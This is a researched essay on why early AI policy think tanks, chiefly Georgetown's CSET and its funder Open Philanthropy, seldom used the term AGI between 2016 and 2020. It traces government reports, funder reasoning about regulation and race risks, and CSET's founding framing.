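# How early AI governance think tanks avoided the language of artificial general intelligence

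## What "AGI" meant in policy circles between 2016 and 2020

Between 2016 and 2020, a few philanthropic funders who were worried about very powerful future AI paid for new policy research programs. The largest was the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. Its researchers wrote as national security analysts, mostly about the AI of the time and what it depended on, such as skilled workers and chips. They seldom mentioned artificial general intelligence (AGI), although worry about something like it had motivated much of the funding. No known CSET document prohibits the term. "Avoided" therefore describes what the center published, which is not enough to establish a motive.

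Officials in this period knew the term "AGI". The White House published a definition in 2016, and a few months later scientists used the term in the title of a report for the Pentagon. Most of these officials and scientists believed that AGI was decades away and that current policy could proceed without taking it into account.

### Three overlapping terms

AGI has no agreed definition, but it roughly means AI that can do most or all of the cognitive work a person can do. The closest thing to an official American definition is in *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), a report by the National Science and Technology Council, the White House body that coordinates science policy across federal agencies. The report defines "General AI", or AGI, as a "notional future AI system" whose behavior is "at least as advanced as a person across the full range of cognitive tasks".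 It contrasts this with Narrow AI, which handles one kind of task, such as translating text or recognizing images. All AI in use in 2016 was narrow.

Superintelligence means AI that goes well beyond human ability. People often conflate it with AGI because of the idea of an "intelligence explosion", which the Council also described. In this scenario, a machine intelligent enough to design AI systems designs a better one, which designs a better one still, and machines soon far surpass people. In a footnote, the Council doubted that such growth was likely or even possible, and thought it just as plausible that machine intelligence would keep rising gradually after passing the human level. On that view, the world could have AGI for many years without superintelligence.

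Transformative AI is a term from Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded most of these programs (renamed Coefficient Giving in late 2025). *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky 2016) defined it roughly as AI that brings about a transition comparable to or bigger than the agricultural or industrial revolution. The definition covers any AI with effects on that scale, regardless of how it works or how many things it can do.

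*Our AI Governance Grantmaking So Far* (December 2020), by Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on the foundation's AI governance grants, gives an example of AI that has effects on the scale of the Industrial Revolution without being AGI. The United States and Russia hand key parts of nuclear command and control to a small set of narrow, limited AI systems, and this automation becomes the main cause of a large nuclear war that neither country intended. None of the systems comes near AGI, since none could do any other job. Muehlhauser hoped that the scenario was very unlikely, and he added that it might not resemble the risks his foundation would spend money on. Conversely, a fully general system that cost more to run than the staff it could replace would count as AGI but might change very little until the price fell.

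The word "transformative" could also mislead. Open Philanthropy published a note explaining that it meant something much larger than what other people called "transformative technologies" or a "4th industrial revolution". The White House report used the word in its ordinary sense, noting that many people had compared the promise of AI to the "transformative impacts of advancements in mobile computing". In 2016 a funder and an official could both have called AI transformative while expecting changes of very different sizes, one on the scale of the steam engine and the other on the scale of the smartphone.

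### The expert view in 2016

*Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030*, published in September 2016, was the first report of the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, a Stanford University project whose organizers hope to continue the series for at least a century. A panel of seventeen experts considered eight areas of life, from transport to entertainment, in a typical North American city fifteen years ahead. They "found no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind" and wrote that superhuman robots were not "on the horizon or probably even possible". They reasoned that each application needed years of specialized research and its own careful construction, so success at one task did little to help with the next.

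The panel of prominent AI researchers also argued that alarm itself was harmful. If society met AI "primarily with fear and suspicion", they wrote, the resulting missteps would slow the technology or drive it underground, and work on safety and reliability would suffer. Anyone who wanted to raise loss of control with policymakers now had to contend with the panel's argument.

The panel was more concerned about economics. It called the sudden replacement of all human jobs within a generation "highly unlikely", but thought that in the long run a majority of citizens might find their labor worth too little to pay for an acceptable standard of living. Its policy advice was modest by comparison. It recommended building technical expertise at every level of government, removing legal obstacles to research on the fairness and security of AI systems, and increasing funding for research on AI's effects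 on society. A think tank could help build government expertise without mentioning AGI. The panel did not cover military uses, because the standing committee that oversees the Stanford project had asked it to study city life. This left open the subject that CSET would later take up.

Two of the project's leaders later explained why it had left out general intelligence. *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence* (Grosz and Stone, 2018) reported that the panel had deliberately given little weight to views it thought too optimistic or too pessimistic. Grosz and Stone argued that research and business were moving toward AI for particular uses, while a general-purpose AI "remains science fiction". As an example, they said people assume that a machine able to drive could also learn to fold laundry, but the two jobs need very different algorithms. This was a fair description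 of the systems of 2018 but a weaker guide to 2030, because it assumed that AI would continue to be built one application at a time.

### What the White House concluded

The Council's report followed in October 2016, after five public workshops and a call for comments that drew 161 responses. According to its cover letter, machines were "very unlikely" to match or exceed broad human intelligence within 20 years. The report also cited a consensus among private-sector experts, shared by the Council's technology committee, that General AI was "at least decades" away.

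The evidence in the report was less clear-cut. The Council cited a survey of AI researchers in which half of the respondents gave human-level General AI at least a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2040. That is only four years after the cover letter's 20-year window closes, so the survey and the letter are hard to reconcile. The Council called the survey's predictions highly uncertain, with some reason. It cited a review of 95 forecasts made between 1950 and 2012, most of which had put General AI in "the next 20 years". It also recalled that Herb Simon, a founder of the field, had predicted in 1957 that computers would beat people at chess within a decade, which ended up taking forty years.

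The Council concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy" because the government should adopt "almost exactly the same policies" in the near to medium term whether or not the fears were justified. It argued that the best way to prepare for speculative risks was to work on the security, privacy and safety problems already visible, while funding some research on longer-term capabilities.

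Someone who took AGI very seriously could accept that reasoning and spend a career on near-term AI policy without hiding anything. But the argument fails if preparing for AGI requires something that nobody would build for present-day AI, or something that takes so long that work has to start before the danger is visible.

The disagreement over probabilities was narrower than it looks. In the same year, Open Philanthropy put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 at 10 percent or more, a view it described as very contentious. Officials could call a 10 percent chance "very unlikely" without contradicting the foundation, but they differed with it over how much to do in response.

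The Council asked researchers what signs would tell the government that General AI was getting nearer. One they suggested was a housecleaning robot as capable as a person across the full range of routine chores. Another was "transfer learning", in which a system that had learned to translate English into Spanish could use that knowledge to learn much faster to translate Chinese into French or write Russian poetry. The Council recommended that a federal subcommittee track such milestones and report on them to senior officials, and that the government watch for them in other countries.

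People who worried about AGI were fairly pleased with the White House report. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI, called it "very promising" in *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) and quoted its line about research on longer-term capabilities. Hibbard (2016), in *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI*, mocked the report's comparison with mobile computing. He thought the right comparison was with the first appearance of life on Earth and the evolution of the human brain, and he suspected that officials knew better but wanted to avoid alarming the public. The report itself counts against that guess, because officials hiding the subject would be unlikely to print a scenario that leaves humans "no longer in control of their destiny at best and extinct at worst".

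JASON, a group of scientists that advises the Defense Department, was harsher. Its January 2017 report, *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence*, said the claimed existential threats from AI "seem at best uninformed", a line MIRI (2017) quoted in a newsletter. JASON cited the Stanford panel in support, and the White House had also drawn on the panel's report, so the apparent consensus rested partly on one group of experts.

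Some people used the term openly. In its 2017 report on global risks, the World Economic Forum discussed an AGI that might work out how to improve itself into a superintelligence, and suggested that it "may be prudent" to think such scenarios through. That August, the Foresight Institute, a technology nonprofit, held a workshop in San Francisco on AGI timelines and policy. The resulting white paper, *Artificial General Intelligence* (Duettmann, 2017), names staff from MIRI, Google Brain and research centers on catastrophic risk, among others. Most of those named were specialists who already took the question seriously.

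### Musk and the governors

The best-known warning to American politicians came from Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, who spoke to the National Governors Association in Rhode Island on 15 July 2017. When Governor Brian Sandoval of Nevada asked whether robots were going to take everybody's jobs, Musk replied that "AI is a fundamental existential risk for human civilization", according to a blog's transcript, e-Discovery Team's *Elon Musk Governor’s Interview*. Morris (2017), in *Elon Musk Says Artificial Intelligence Is the ‘Greatest Risk We Face’*, also quoted him calling AI "the greatest risk we face as a civilization", but that phrase is not in the transcript.

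Musk never used the term AGI in the transcribed exchange, but he described the idea. He told the governors that robots "will do everything better than us", and added "Bar nothing". He argued that governments usually set up a regulatory agency only years after bad things happen and the public protests. That had been tolerable for cars and faulty drugs, which hurt some people without endangering society as a whole, but with AI a reaction would come too late. He also argued that a company that held back while its rivals raced ahead would be crushed, so only a regulator could tell all of them to pause until the technology was safe.

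This directly challenged the Council's claim that the same policies would be appropriate either way. A regulator with the power to halt every leading developer makes sense if Musk's fears are right but is hard to justify if they are wrong.

WNCW's *Elon Musk Warns Governors* (2017), an NPR report, described some politicians as skeptical about regulating a technology still in development. Musk told the governors that the first step would only be for government to gain "insight" into current research. The report also quoted critics who said he cared less about saving the world than about "buffing his brand". He told the governors that people would not know how to react until they saw robots going down the street killing people. That image can't have helped his case, since the Stanford panel had dismissed frightening film robots as fiction in the first line of its overview.

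In 2025, Berger and Oehlsen wrote in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* that several companies worth hundreds of billions of dollars directly aim to build AGI. They judged that Open Philanthropy's 2016 forecast, which had felt very bold, now looked accurate or even conservative.

### What a think tank does

A think tank is a research organization that writes for people who make decisions. It has no formal power, so its influence depends on officials being willing to listen. Its staff publish reports, brief officials and congressional aides, testify before committees, and sometimes take government jobs, where they can act on their earlier recommendations.

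Muehlhauser's post opens with a successful case of foundation-funded policy research. As the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, with more than 27,000 nuclear weapons on its territory, the Carnegie and MacArthur foundations paid for a task force on the danger. Ash Carter and his co-authors wrote the task force's report, and shortly before it came out, Carnegie's president arranged for them to present their findings to Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar. Nunn later spoke of the report's "astounding effect". Carter, who later became Secretary of Defense, helped to draft the legislation that followed, and by 2013 the resulting program had dismantled or eliminated more than 7,600 warheads.

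The report deserves only part of the credit. By Carter's own account, which Muehlhauser quotes in a footnote, the senators and their aides were already working on a similar scheme. The briefing reached people who were ready for it, and it concerned weapons that nobody doubted existed. A program that opened its first briefing in 2018 by talking about machines overtaking humanity would have had neither advantage. This is a reason to expect programs to be cautious about the term, though it doesn't show that any particular program was cautious for that reason.

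People move between government and think tanks in both directions. Jason Matheny directed IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, when he co-chaired the task force behind NITRD's *National AI R&D Strategic Plan*, the companion to the White House report. He later became CSET's founding director.

CSET opened in early 2019, with Open Philanthropy as its main funder. Oxford's Governance of AI program (GovAI), which also received Open Philanthropy grants, had started in 2018 inside the university's Future of Humanity Institute. The Center for a New American Security, an established Washington defense think tank with many donors, also set up a task force on AI and national security in 2018.

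## Why the main funder wanted caution

Open Philanthropy explained its AI funding publicly and at length, usually listing its doubts. Its documents suggest four reasons for caution: early regulation might do harm, talk of powerful AI might feed a race, nobody knew which policies would help, and officials would listen only to advisers they trusted. The foundation stated some of this outright, and the rest is inference. On the whole, these reasons support giving modest advice more than they support saying nothing about AGI.

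### A forecast that outsiders could not check

In the 2016 forecast, Holden Karnofsky, the foundation's co-founder and chief executive, said he was "fairly (not highly) confident" that the most thorough investigation possible would put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 at 10 percent or more. He was highly confident that it would find the chance was at least 1 percent.

Karnofsky found the published evidence thin. In the survey he considered most useful, researchers gave the year by which they saw a 10 percent chance of AI able to do most human professions. The median answer was 2024 and the mean 2034. He suspected that many of the researchers, perhaps all, had answered off the cuff. He put much more weight on long technical discussions with a few advisers, chiefly the machine learning researchers Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, who were close friends of his and, he admitted,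 relatively junior. Much of his view came from conversations that nobody had written up, so he did not expect a blog post to convince skeptics.

In 2019, as CSET was starting work, Karnofsky's *Our Progress in 2018 and Plans for 2019* still listed the 10 percent forecast among the foundation's "debatable views". He wanted his staff to write up the arguments on both sides so that outsiders could criticize them. The forecast was a large part of the reason AI ranked so high among the foundation's causes, but the foundation had not yet made a public case for it that outsiders could examine. A new think tank would have had little to show an official who asked where the 10 percent came from.

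Karnofsky dealt with this uncertainty by preferring work that would be useful in many different futures over work that depended on a precise prediction. Training people fits that rule well, as does advice that helps a government whether or not transformative AI arrives by 2036. The rule gives little guidance on which words an adviser should use.

### The fear of early regulation

The reason the foundation stated most clearly, and repeated, was that a well-meant publicity campaign could backfire. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky described how publicity about catastrophic risk could lead to crude press coverage, which would make premature or badly designed regulation more likely. AI researchers who opposed the regulation would then become hostile to any discussion of the risks, and these were the people whose help the foundation most wanted. Karnofsky believed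 that efforts to raise the profile of AI risk had already distorted press coverage to some degree.

Karnofsky objected to regulating AI at that time because he thought the AI of 2016 posed few risks and did a good deal of good. He expected rules to slow it down or push research underground or abroad. He also distrusted the incentives his own money would create, since people paid to study the misuse of AI would want as much attention as possible for their subject. The Stanford panel gave a similar warning about fear a few months later, but it thought the danger remote, while Karnofsky was making it one of his foundation's top priorities.

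He still did not recommend silence, because he thought the alarm had spread so far that premature regulation was "already a live risk", whatever the foundation did. He was therefore interested in funding institutions that could publicly analyze whether and when governments should step in, even if they ended up only arguing against it. He also wanted people with policy expertise to work through scenarios involving transformative AI, decide how governments and companies should respond in each, and look for signs that one of the scenarios was approaching.

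Karnofsky thought that nearer-term questions, such as how to limit the misuse of surveillance tools and drones, could serve as "jumping-off points for this sort of thinking". A program that studied those questions but never went on to the scenarios would have followed only part of his advice.

### The fear of feeding a race

Daniel Dewey, who ran the foundation's program on risks from advanced AI, gave a talk called *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* (Dewey, 2017) to people from effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good. He asked them to imagine that most of humanity's influence over the world will one day flow through AI systems, much as new sources came to supply most of its energy during the Industrial Revolution. Whoever leads in AI could then gain power at everyone else's expense. Governments and companies that notice this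 may start racing each other, or even fight to stop a rival from getting ahead. A race also makes accidents more likely, because money and time spent on safety can't be used to move faster.

This is the only one of the four reasons that could justify silence. If the trouble begins when powerful people notice what AGI might do for them, briefing them about AGI brings the trouble closer. Dewey did not draw that conclusion. He spoke of their noticing as something to prepare for, and he did not want anyone making up a strategy "on the fly, in a panic at the last minute". He proposed a profession of full-time strategists with plans worked out in advance. He used the term AGI freely in the talk, and the organizers published the transcript. But his audience was friendly, so this doesn't show what he would have wanted a grantee to tell a congressional committee.

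Dewey admitted that the foundation did not know how to create such a profession. No academic field had people who understood geopolitics, machine learning and the history of technology, and the foundation's grants in this area were "pretty scattered and experimental". When a questioner asked how this would help avoid an arms race, he answered that nobody knew what to do, so the foundation should develop experts who might.

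He also said the foundation tested its AI work by asking whether it would be useful if AGI arrived within about twenty years. A grant could pass that test without its recipient ever mentioning AGI, but the strategists Dewey had in mind would have needed to think about AGI as their job.

### What the foundation wrote about the CSET grant

CSET was the foundation's largest attempt to build up expertise of this kind. In January 2019, the foundation granted $55 million over five years to launch the center, according to its public grant page, *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*. That was about half of what it had spent on AI risk up to then, based on the total of over $110 million in Inside Philanthropy's article on the grant, *Important But Neglected*.

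The foundation justified the grant by arguing that policymakers would need good advice. If AI kept improving quickly, it expected demands for government action to become more frequent. That action could greatly affect both the benefits and the risks of AI, depending on details that were "difficult to foresee today". The foundation did not say how policymakers should use the advice.

The foundation agreed with *Technology Roulette*, a report by Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, that national security officials were often too focused on technological superiority. Superiority does nothing to prevent accidents or what Danzig called emergent effects, which appear when the parts of a system interact and can't be seen in any single part. His example was the First World War. The foundation added arms races and "use it or lose it" first strikes, in which a country attacks because it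 fears losing the means to attack if it waits. It thought that a single-minded pursuit of superiority could make such dangers from advanced AI much worse.

This restates Dewey's worry about a race in language that a Pentagon official would recognize. The page refers to "advanced AI" throughout and never uses "AGI" or "transformative AI", although the foundation had coined the latter term and linked to its blog for the fuller argument. CSET's staff reviewed the text before publication. The page doesn't indicate whether anyone chose the vocabulary with officials in mind.

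The foundation listed four reservations:

- Advice on a technology whose risks were still speculative and poorly understood might come too early to be useful.
- By drawing attention to the connection between security and emerging technology, CSET could bring on premature regulation and so do harm.
- The case depended heavily on Jason Matheny, the founding director, and the foundation would have to reconsider its support if he left.
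- Any new organization runs into problems that nobody anticipated.

The reservation about regulation is the closest thing in the funding documents to an understanding about language. The foundation was reassured because it believed that CSET shared its "interest in caution on this front" and was "well-positioned to communicate carefully". But the foundation was worried about attention to AI and security in general, which was CSET's entire subject. Even if CSET never mentioned AGI, every report it published would attract that kind of attention. One of CSET's main goals was to assess technology in "countries of interest to U.S. policy communities", and reports on what rivals are building can encourage a fixation on superiority as easily as reduce it, whether or not they mention AGI.

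### Credibility with officials

The foundation plainly cared whether officials would trust CSET. Before making the grant, it spoke off the record with leaders in defense, intelligence and policymaking, and concluded that they respected Matheny and considered him well informed. It also praised the founding team, which included a former member of the CIA's senior service, a former chief judge of the military appeals court, and a former Pentagon official who had worked on cyber policy. Helen Toner, the director of strategy, had worked at Open Philanthropy and then studied Chinese AI in Beijing.

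It is a reasonable inference that talk of AGI would have damaged this standing, though this is not stated in the documents. JASON's dismissive report to the Defense Department was only two years old. Karnofsky wrote of a related worry that if the foundation promoted research without support from leading AI researchers, people might take work on the risks less seriously in general.

In his December 2020 post on the foundation's grants, Muehlhauser wrote that relatively few people working on AI governance shared its focus on transformative AI, "for understandable reasons". He said the issues were speculative, lay beyond most people's planning horizon, and might be impossible to act on until later. A funder that saw limited interest among specialists could hardly expect more from government officials.

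Credibility is a reason to delay raising a strange-sounding subject, but not to avoid it permanently. An adviser who leaves it out to earn a hearing has to bring it up eventually, or the resulting trust adds nothing that an ordinary defense analyst could not have provided. The grant page contains no plan for raising the subject later.

It is also unclear whether the foundation chose the framing. According to Inside Philanthropy, the concept for CSET came from Matheny, and Muehlhauser said that the foundation had noticed "a lot of demand for advice about AI policy in D.C." over the previous couple of years. Matheny, a former intelligence official proposing a center for people like his former colleagues, might well have written about chips and skilled workers without prompting from a funder. Muehlhauser also told the reporter openly that the foundation was "really focused on that long-term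 consideration in AI development".

### Sign uncertainty

Muehlhauser's post gives the most general of the four reasons. He wanted to find intermediate goals, which a policy group could achieve in the next few years and which would make a good outcome from transformative AI more likely. For many candidates, he could not tell whether success would help or hurt. He called this "sign uncertainty" because the effect could be positive or negative.

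One of his examples was tighter regulation of AI in the United States and Europe. Stricter rules could prevent catastrophes, but they might also give an advantage to developers in countries with lower safety standards and less interest in cooperation. If enough of the work moved there, the world could end up less safe even if the rules succeeded at home. The net effect depends on how much work would move and how much less safe it would be there, and nobody had good estimates of either.

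His other example was speeding up AI development in general. Faster progress could mean faster economic growth, and in a growing economy one group's gain need not be another's loss, so politics may become more cooperative. That would help countries manage a dangerous technology together. But faster progress would also leave less time to develop, test and put in place the technical safeguards and laws that transformative AI requires. Muehlhauser did not say which effect he thought was larger.

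The foundation had grown less sure of its early doubts about regulating AI. In 2016 Karnofsky thought that regulation would "probably" be unhelpful or worse. The foundation wrote on the 2019 grant page that it "could be premature and might be harmful", and by the end of 2020 Muehlhauser was presenting the matter as an open question. These statements came from different writers, and AI had changed over those years.

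In a footnote, Muehlhauser used invented numbers to show how much a chance of harm matters. In his example, a $1 million grant has a 40 percent chance of producing 100 units of some social benefit and a 60 percent chance of producing nothing. Its expected benefit is 0.4 × 100 = 40 units, so the foundation pays $25,000 per expected unit.

If a third of those failures did damage instead of nothing, the grant would have a 40 percent chance of producing 100 units, a 20 percent chance of destroying 100 units, and a 40 percent chance of having no effect. The expected benefit would fall by half, to (0.4 × 100) − (0.2 × 100) = 20 units, or $50,000 per unit, even though the grant would be twice as likely to do great good as great harm.

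When the possible gain and loss are equal in size, the expected benefit is 100 times the difference between the chance of success and the chance of harm. At a 40 percent chance of harm, this grant would be worth nothing on average, even if skilled people ran it. The foundation tried to fund only work that met a minimum benefit per dollar, and was still deciding on that minimum for grants like these. With an illustrative limit of $30,000 per unit of benefit, it would make the harmless grant and refuse the risky one.

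Muehlhauser connected this to the foundation's approach of "hits-based giving", which, like venture capital, accepts many failures for the sake of a few large successes. That approach can tolerate many grants that achieve nothing, but it copes much less well with grants that backfire. He had encountered uncertainty about whether a grant would do good or harm more often in AI governance than in some of the foundation's other areas, such as technical research on making AI do what its designers intend.

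### From doubt to a list of grants

A funder that does not know which policies are good can pay people to find out. Muehlhauser wrote that the foundation supported research into how AI might develop and which goals would help, for example at GovAI. It supported careers and scholarships, on the theory that capable people would be useful whatever the right policies turned out to be. It also paid for advice and training for governments, for which he named CSET and the Wilson Center, a Washington institute that ran AI seminars for congressional staff. He associated both with technology competition between great powers.

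The foundation thought one goal met its standard: developing better methods of assurance, the testing and evidence that justify confidence in a system, and making more people aware of how hard assurance is. This is a rare case where the near-term and long-term arguments support the same report. A military commander has reason to want better assurance for the image-recognition software of 2020, and someone overseeing a far more capable system would want it more.

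Beyond that, Muehlhauser said he had no concrete list of goals because his expectations kept changing. The foundation therefore had no finished set of AGI policies for CSET to promote, openly or quietly.

He expected much of the foundation's future funding to go to "more immediate, tractable issues of AI governance", as long as the foundation believed the work had a decent chance of improving the outcome of transformative AI. Grantees did not need to be interested in transformative AI themselves, so some may not have mentioned it in their reports simply because they had never thought about it.

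In the same passage, Muehlhauser wrote that some of the work the foundation funded would explicitly analyze the very long-run effects of AI, which suggests that it did not want silence everywhere. It had given grants to the Future of Humanity Institute, where Nick Bostrom worked on superintelligence, and Dewey said that it had funded MIRI. While it funded CSET, the foundation was also paying for open discussion of AGI, mostly in places that officials did not read.

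Uncertainty about whether a policy would help or harm is a poor reason to avoid the subject of AGI in particular. Muehlhauser's doubts apply equally to tighter regulation and faster development, which people often propose for ordinary reasons. A cautious funder should hesitate to push either, whether or not the accompanying report mentions AGI. He conceded that even the work he admired, including a 2020 analysis of computer chip supply chains, had probably improved the odds of a good outcome only very slightly, and typically with some uncertainty about whether it had helped or harmed.

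His reasoning does apply to telling officials about AGI, although he did not use that example. They might respond by funding safety research and talking to rivals, or by trying to build AGI first. Dewey's worry about races is a reason to take the second possibility seriously. But it is just as uncertain whether saying nothing would do more good or harm, because officials who have not heard of AGI can neither start a race over it nor prepare for it.

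Karnofsky wrote that a philanthropist should treat a twenty-year window as "urgent" because fields and institutions take a long time to grow. By his estimate, there was at least a 10% chance that the people who most needed to understand transformative AI would have to deal with it by 2036. This timeline supports spending a few years building trust on other subjects, but it becomes a weaker reason for silence each year.

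Open Philanthropy was content with CSET's work. In August 2021 it recommended another $38.9 million for the center over three years, on top of $8 million that January. CSET announced that its funding for 2019 to 2025 now exceeded $100 million. By then the center had produced more than 120 reports, so Open Philanthropy could see how seldom they mentioned AGI. It classified the new grant, like its earlier funding, under potential risks from advanced AI.

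## How CSET presented itself in 2019

Georgetown University announced CSET on 28 February 2019. Muehlhauser (2019), in *Supporting a New Technology Security Policy Think Tank*, covered the announcement in two sentences with a link to the grant page. According to Georgetown University's *Largest U.S. Center on Artificial Intelligence Policy Comes to Georgetown*, the $55 million grant would create the country's largest center on AI and policy, and Georgetown had won the grant over several other top-25 universities.

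Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director, said its offices would be beside Georgetown's law school, next to the Capitol, because talking to lawmakers and officials was critical to the center's goals. In Georgetown University's *Q&A With Jason Matheny*, he said that as a government officer he had to decide which technologies the country should develop and which it needed defenses against, usually with less data and analysis than he wanted. He hoped CSET would give his former colleagues the kind of analysis he had lacked.

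Helen Toner, the director of strategy, gave a longer account that July when Robert Wiblin interviewed her for the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on careers that do good. The transcript appears in Wiblin and Harris (2019), *Helen Toner on the new 30-person research group in DC*. She said CSET was able to start because officials wanted help with AI, Matheny was able to lead it, and people in Washington already respected Georgetown.

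### Staff and research plan

CSET's senior staff came mostly from government and security studies. The founding team included former CIA, Pentagon and military-court officials. Open Philanthropy also listed Ben Buchanan, who had written a book on cybersecurity and relations between states. Dewey Murdick, who led the data science team and later became CSET's director, had run science analytics at the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative.

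Some of the staff had backgrounds much closer to AGI. Matheny told Georgetown that his initial team included DeepMind's former principal for research and strategy and a former policy and ethics adviser at OpenAI, two companies that were openly trying to build it. He had worked on existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future, at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, according to the introduction to his 2016 talk to effective altruists, *Government Driven Science and Technology*. Nathan Labenz, host of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, said in the episode *Helen Toner* that Toner had seen a need to prepare for the possibility of transformative AI since 2016. This is Labenz's description rather than her own, but it fits her earlier job at Open Philanthropy.

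Matheny divided the research into three streams. One was scientific and industrial competitiveness, which CSET would measure by tracking investment, publications, data and hardware in different countries. Another was talent and knowledge, which covered how to design trade and workforce policies for a global competition in AI, and how companies, universities and governments could protect information from theft. The third was AI's interaction with other technologies, such as cyber weapons, and how competing nations could avoid "technological accidents and strategic miscalculation".

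The last stream is closest to the funder's stated worries about accidents and arms races. A researcher could have used it to study what happens when rival governments rush to deploy systems far more capable than those of 2019, although Matheny didn't suggest that. The other two streams cover who has the people, the chips and the money. That information is useful to a government that wants to win a competition, and almost as useful to one that wants to know how close a competitor is to something dangerous.

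Toner said CSET's data scientists would collect openly available material, such as research papers, investment records, job postings and résumés, which she thought the intelligence agencies tended to overlook because it was open. Research fellows would spend several months on each project and write a long report, with a shorter version such as an op-ed for people who would never read it. Each report would also serve as an excuse to call officials and ask for a meeting. Besides these long projects, CSET would quickly answer narrower questions from particular agencies.

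She thought most of a center's value would come from specific proposals, such as three changes to a visa process, rather than from brilliant new ideas. Officials had no time to compare options themselves. She was wary of anyone, including CSET, trying to carry out a "grand AI strategy".

Matheny promised that CSET would focus on AI for its first two years and then branch out to other subjects. Toner said the center had considered starting with biotechnology but thought a center at Johns Hopkins University already covered that field very well. Quantum computing and hypersonic weapons were candidates for later. She guessed that AI would still be important in two years, but allowed that machine learning might "do a bit of a blockchain" and drop out of sight, in which case CSET would move on.

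CSET's main funder thought transformative AI had at least a 10 percent chance of arriving by 2036, but CSET's public description of itself in 2019 included little of that forecast. Though strange given the funder's views, this makes sense for an organization that wanted to follow officials' needs.

### The later grants

Open Philanthropy added to its first grant to CSET twice in 2021, both times for general support. Good Ventures, a foundation that makes grants on Open Philanthropy's recommendation, lists both additions, and its *Center for Security and Emerging Technology* (2021) gives the larger amount.

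| Date | Grant |
|---|---|
| January 2019 | $55.00 million over five years |
| January 2021 | $8.00 million |
| August 2021 | $38.92 million over three years |
| Total | $101.92 million |

CSET announced that Open Philanthropy had increased its grant by $42 million, bringing total funds to more than $100 million for 2019 to 2025. The $42 million is $3.08 million more than the August 2021 grant. CSET can't have included the January grant, because the two 2021 grants total $46.92 million. Neither announcement explains the difference.

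The first grant and the new $42 million add up to only $97 million, so CSET's total of "more than $100 million" must also have included the January grant or money from smaller donors such as the Hewlett Foundation. Adding the January grant brings the total to $105 million by CSET's figures, or $101.92 million by Open Philanthropy's. The Hoya, Georgetown's student newspaper, called the new money the third round of funding, which matches Open Philanthropy's list. Murdick told the paper that the first grant had been "basically a risk" and that the new one validated the center's work.

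Open Philanthropy remained by far CSET's most important donor. CSET's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) lists it alone in the top category, for gifts of $10 million or more.

### Skynet and Flubber

When Georgetown asked Matheny how accurately the press presented AI, he said it sometimes exaggerated what current systems could do. In his view, people should worry less about the systems' power than about how easily they broke, and anyone with an undergraduate's knowledge of computer science could fool most of them. He called them "pretty primitive" and said they would not lead to Skynet, the military network that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films. They were more likely to lead to "digital Flubber", a reference to the bouncing goo that causes chaos in a Disney comedy.

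Matheny had used the joke before CSET existed, at an event for a government technology audience on 7 March 2018, when he ran IARPA. Nextgov's *This is Why the IARPA Director Doesn’t Worry About Self-Aware Artificial Intelligence* (2018) reported his explanation that Flubber meant badly engineered systems that were vulnerable to error or attack. He also said he was much less concerned about machines becoming sentient than about other ways they could fail.

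He had used it at Harvard too, apparently in late 2017 or early 2018. In the transcript of the Belfer Center's *The Public Policy Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*, the moderator, Eric Rosenbach, a former Pentagon chief of staff, quotes Vladimir Putin as saying that the leader in AI would rule the world, Elon Musk as saying that competition over AI was the most likely cause of a third world war, and Mark Zuckerberg as saying that Musk's doomsday talk was irresponsible. When Rosenbach asked which of them was right, Matheny asked whether there was a fourth option.

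He then said that, "without getting too exotic", he worried about machines that did the wrong thing because their programmers had specified the task badly or their sensors fed them errors. His examples were trading programs and power grids that had already gone out of control.

The comparison with Skynet does not rule out AGI. Skynet is self-aware and hostile, while the White House's 2016 definition of AGI concerns only how well a system performs. A staff member at MIRI could have agreed with everything Matheny said at Harvard, where he described a system that carries out a badly specified task. Many of the researchers who worried about AGI worried about exactly that problem, and they expected it to get worse as systems became more capable.

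He gave Georgetown a narrower version, in which the trouble with Flubber was that it was primitive and broke easily. Better engineering might fix that, so a listener could reasonably conclude that more advanced AI would be safer. Most people in either audience probably took him to mean simply that only filmgoers worried about very powerful machines.

Matheny discussed catastrophe in public, but his example didn't involve AGI. At Harvard he described Perimeter, a highly automated Russian system meant to launch a nuclear counterstrike even if an attack destroyed the Kremlin. He said a false sensor reading or a computer error could start a war, and he was surprised the subject didn't come up more often. Past false alarms had ended safely, he said, because each time a person looked at the data and decided it made no sense.

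An audience member then asked Matheny to look 10 or 15 years ahead, to AI "way beyond what we have today". In the questioner's scenario, a computer predicted a 73 percent chance that China would attack the following week and recommended that the Pentagon strike first, based on 100 trillion simulations that nobody could check. Matheny replied that governments had faced this dilemma for decades. He said that he couldn't follow every parameter of a linear regression either, and that officials had never handed their decisions over to statistical models of military tension.

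This was a fair answer about how officials treat forecasts, but it didn't address the scenario the questioner had asked him to imagine. A regression model has no record of being right where people were wrong. Officials would find it much harder to overrule a machine that did, particularly if the other side was following the advice of such a machine.

### Electricity and advanced statistics

A few weeks before the interview, Toner had testified to a congressional commission on China. She thought officials tended to picture AI as something like a rocket or an aircraft, which the United States could keep inside its borders. Her comparisons were meant to help them see it as a broad set of methods that researchers shared freely online.

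She therefore preferred to compare AI to electricity rather than nuclear weapons. A country either has nuclear weapons or it doesn't, and an enemy can try to count them. But AI gradually improves software of every kind, so nobody can say whether a country's armed forces "have" it. Even autonomous weapons are hard to count, since a land mine might qualify as one.

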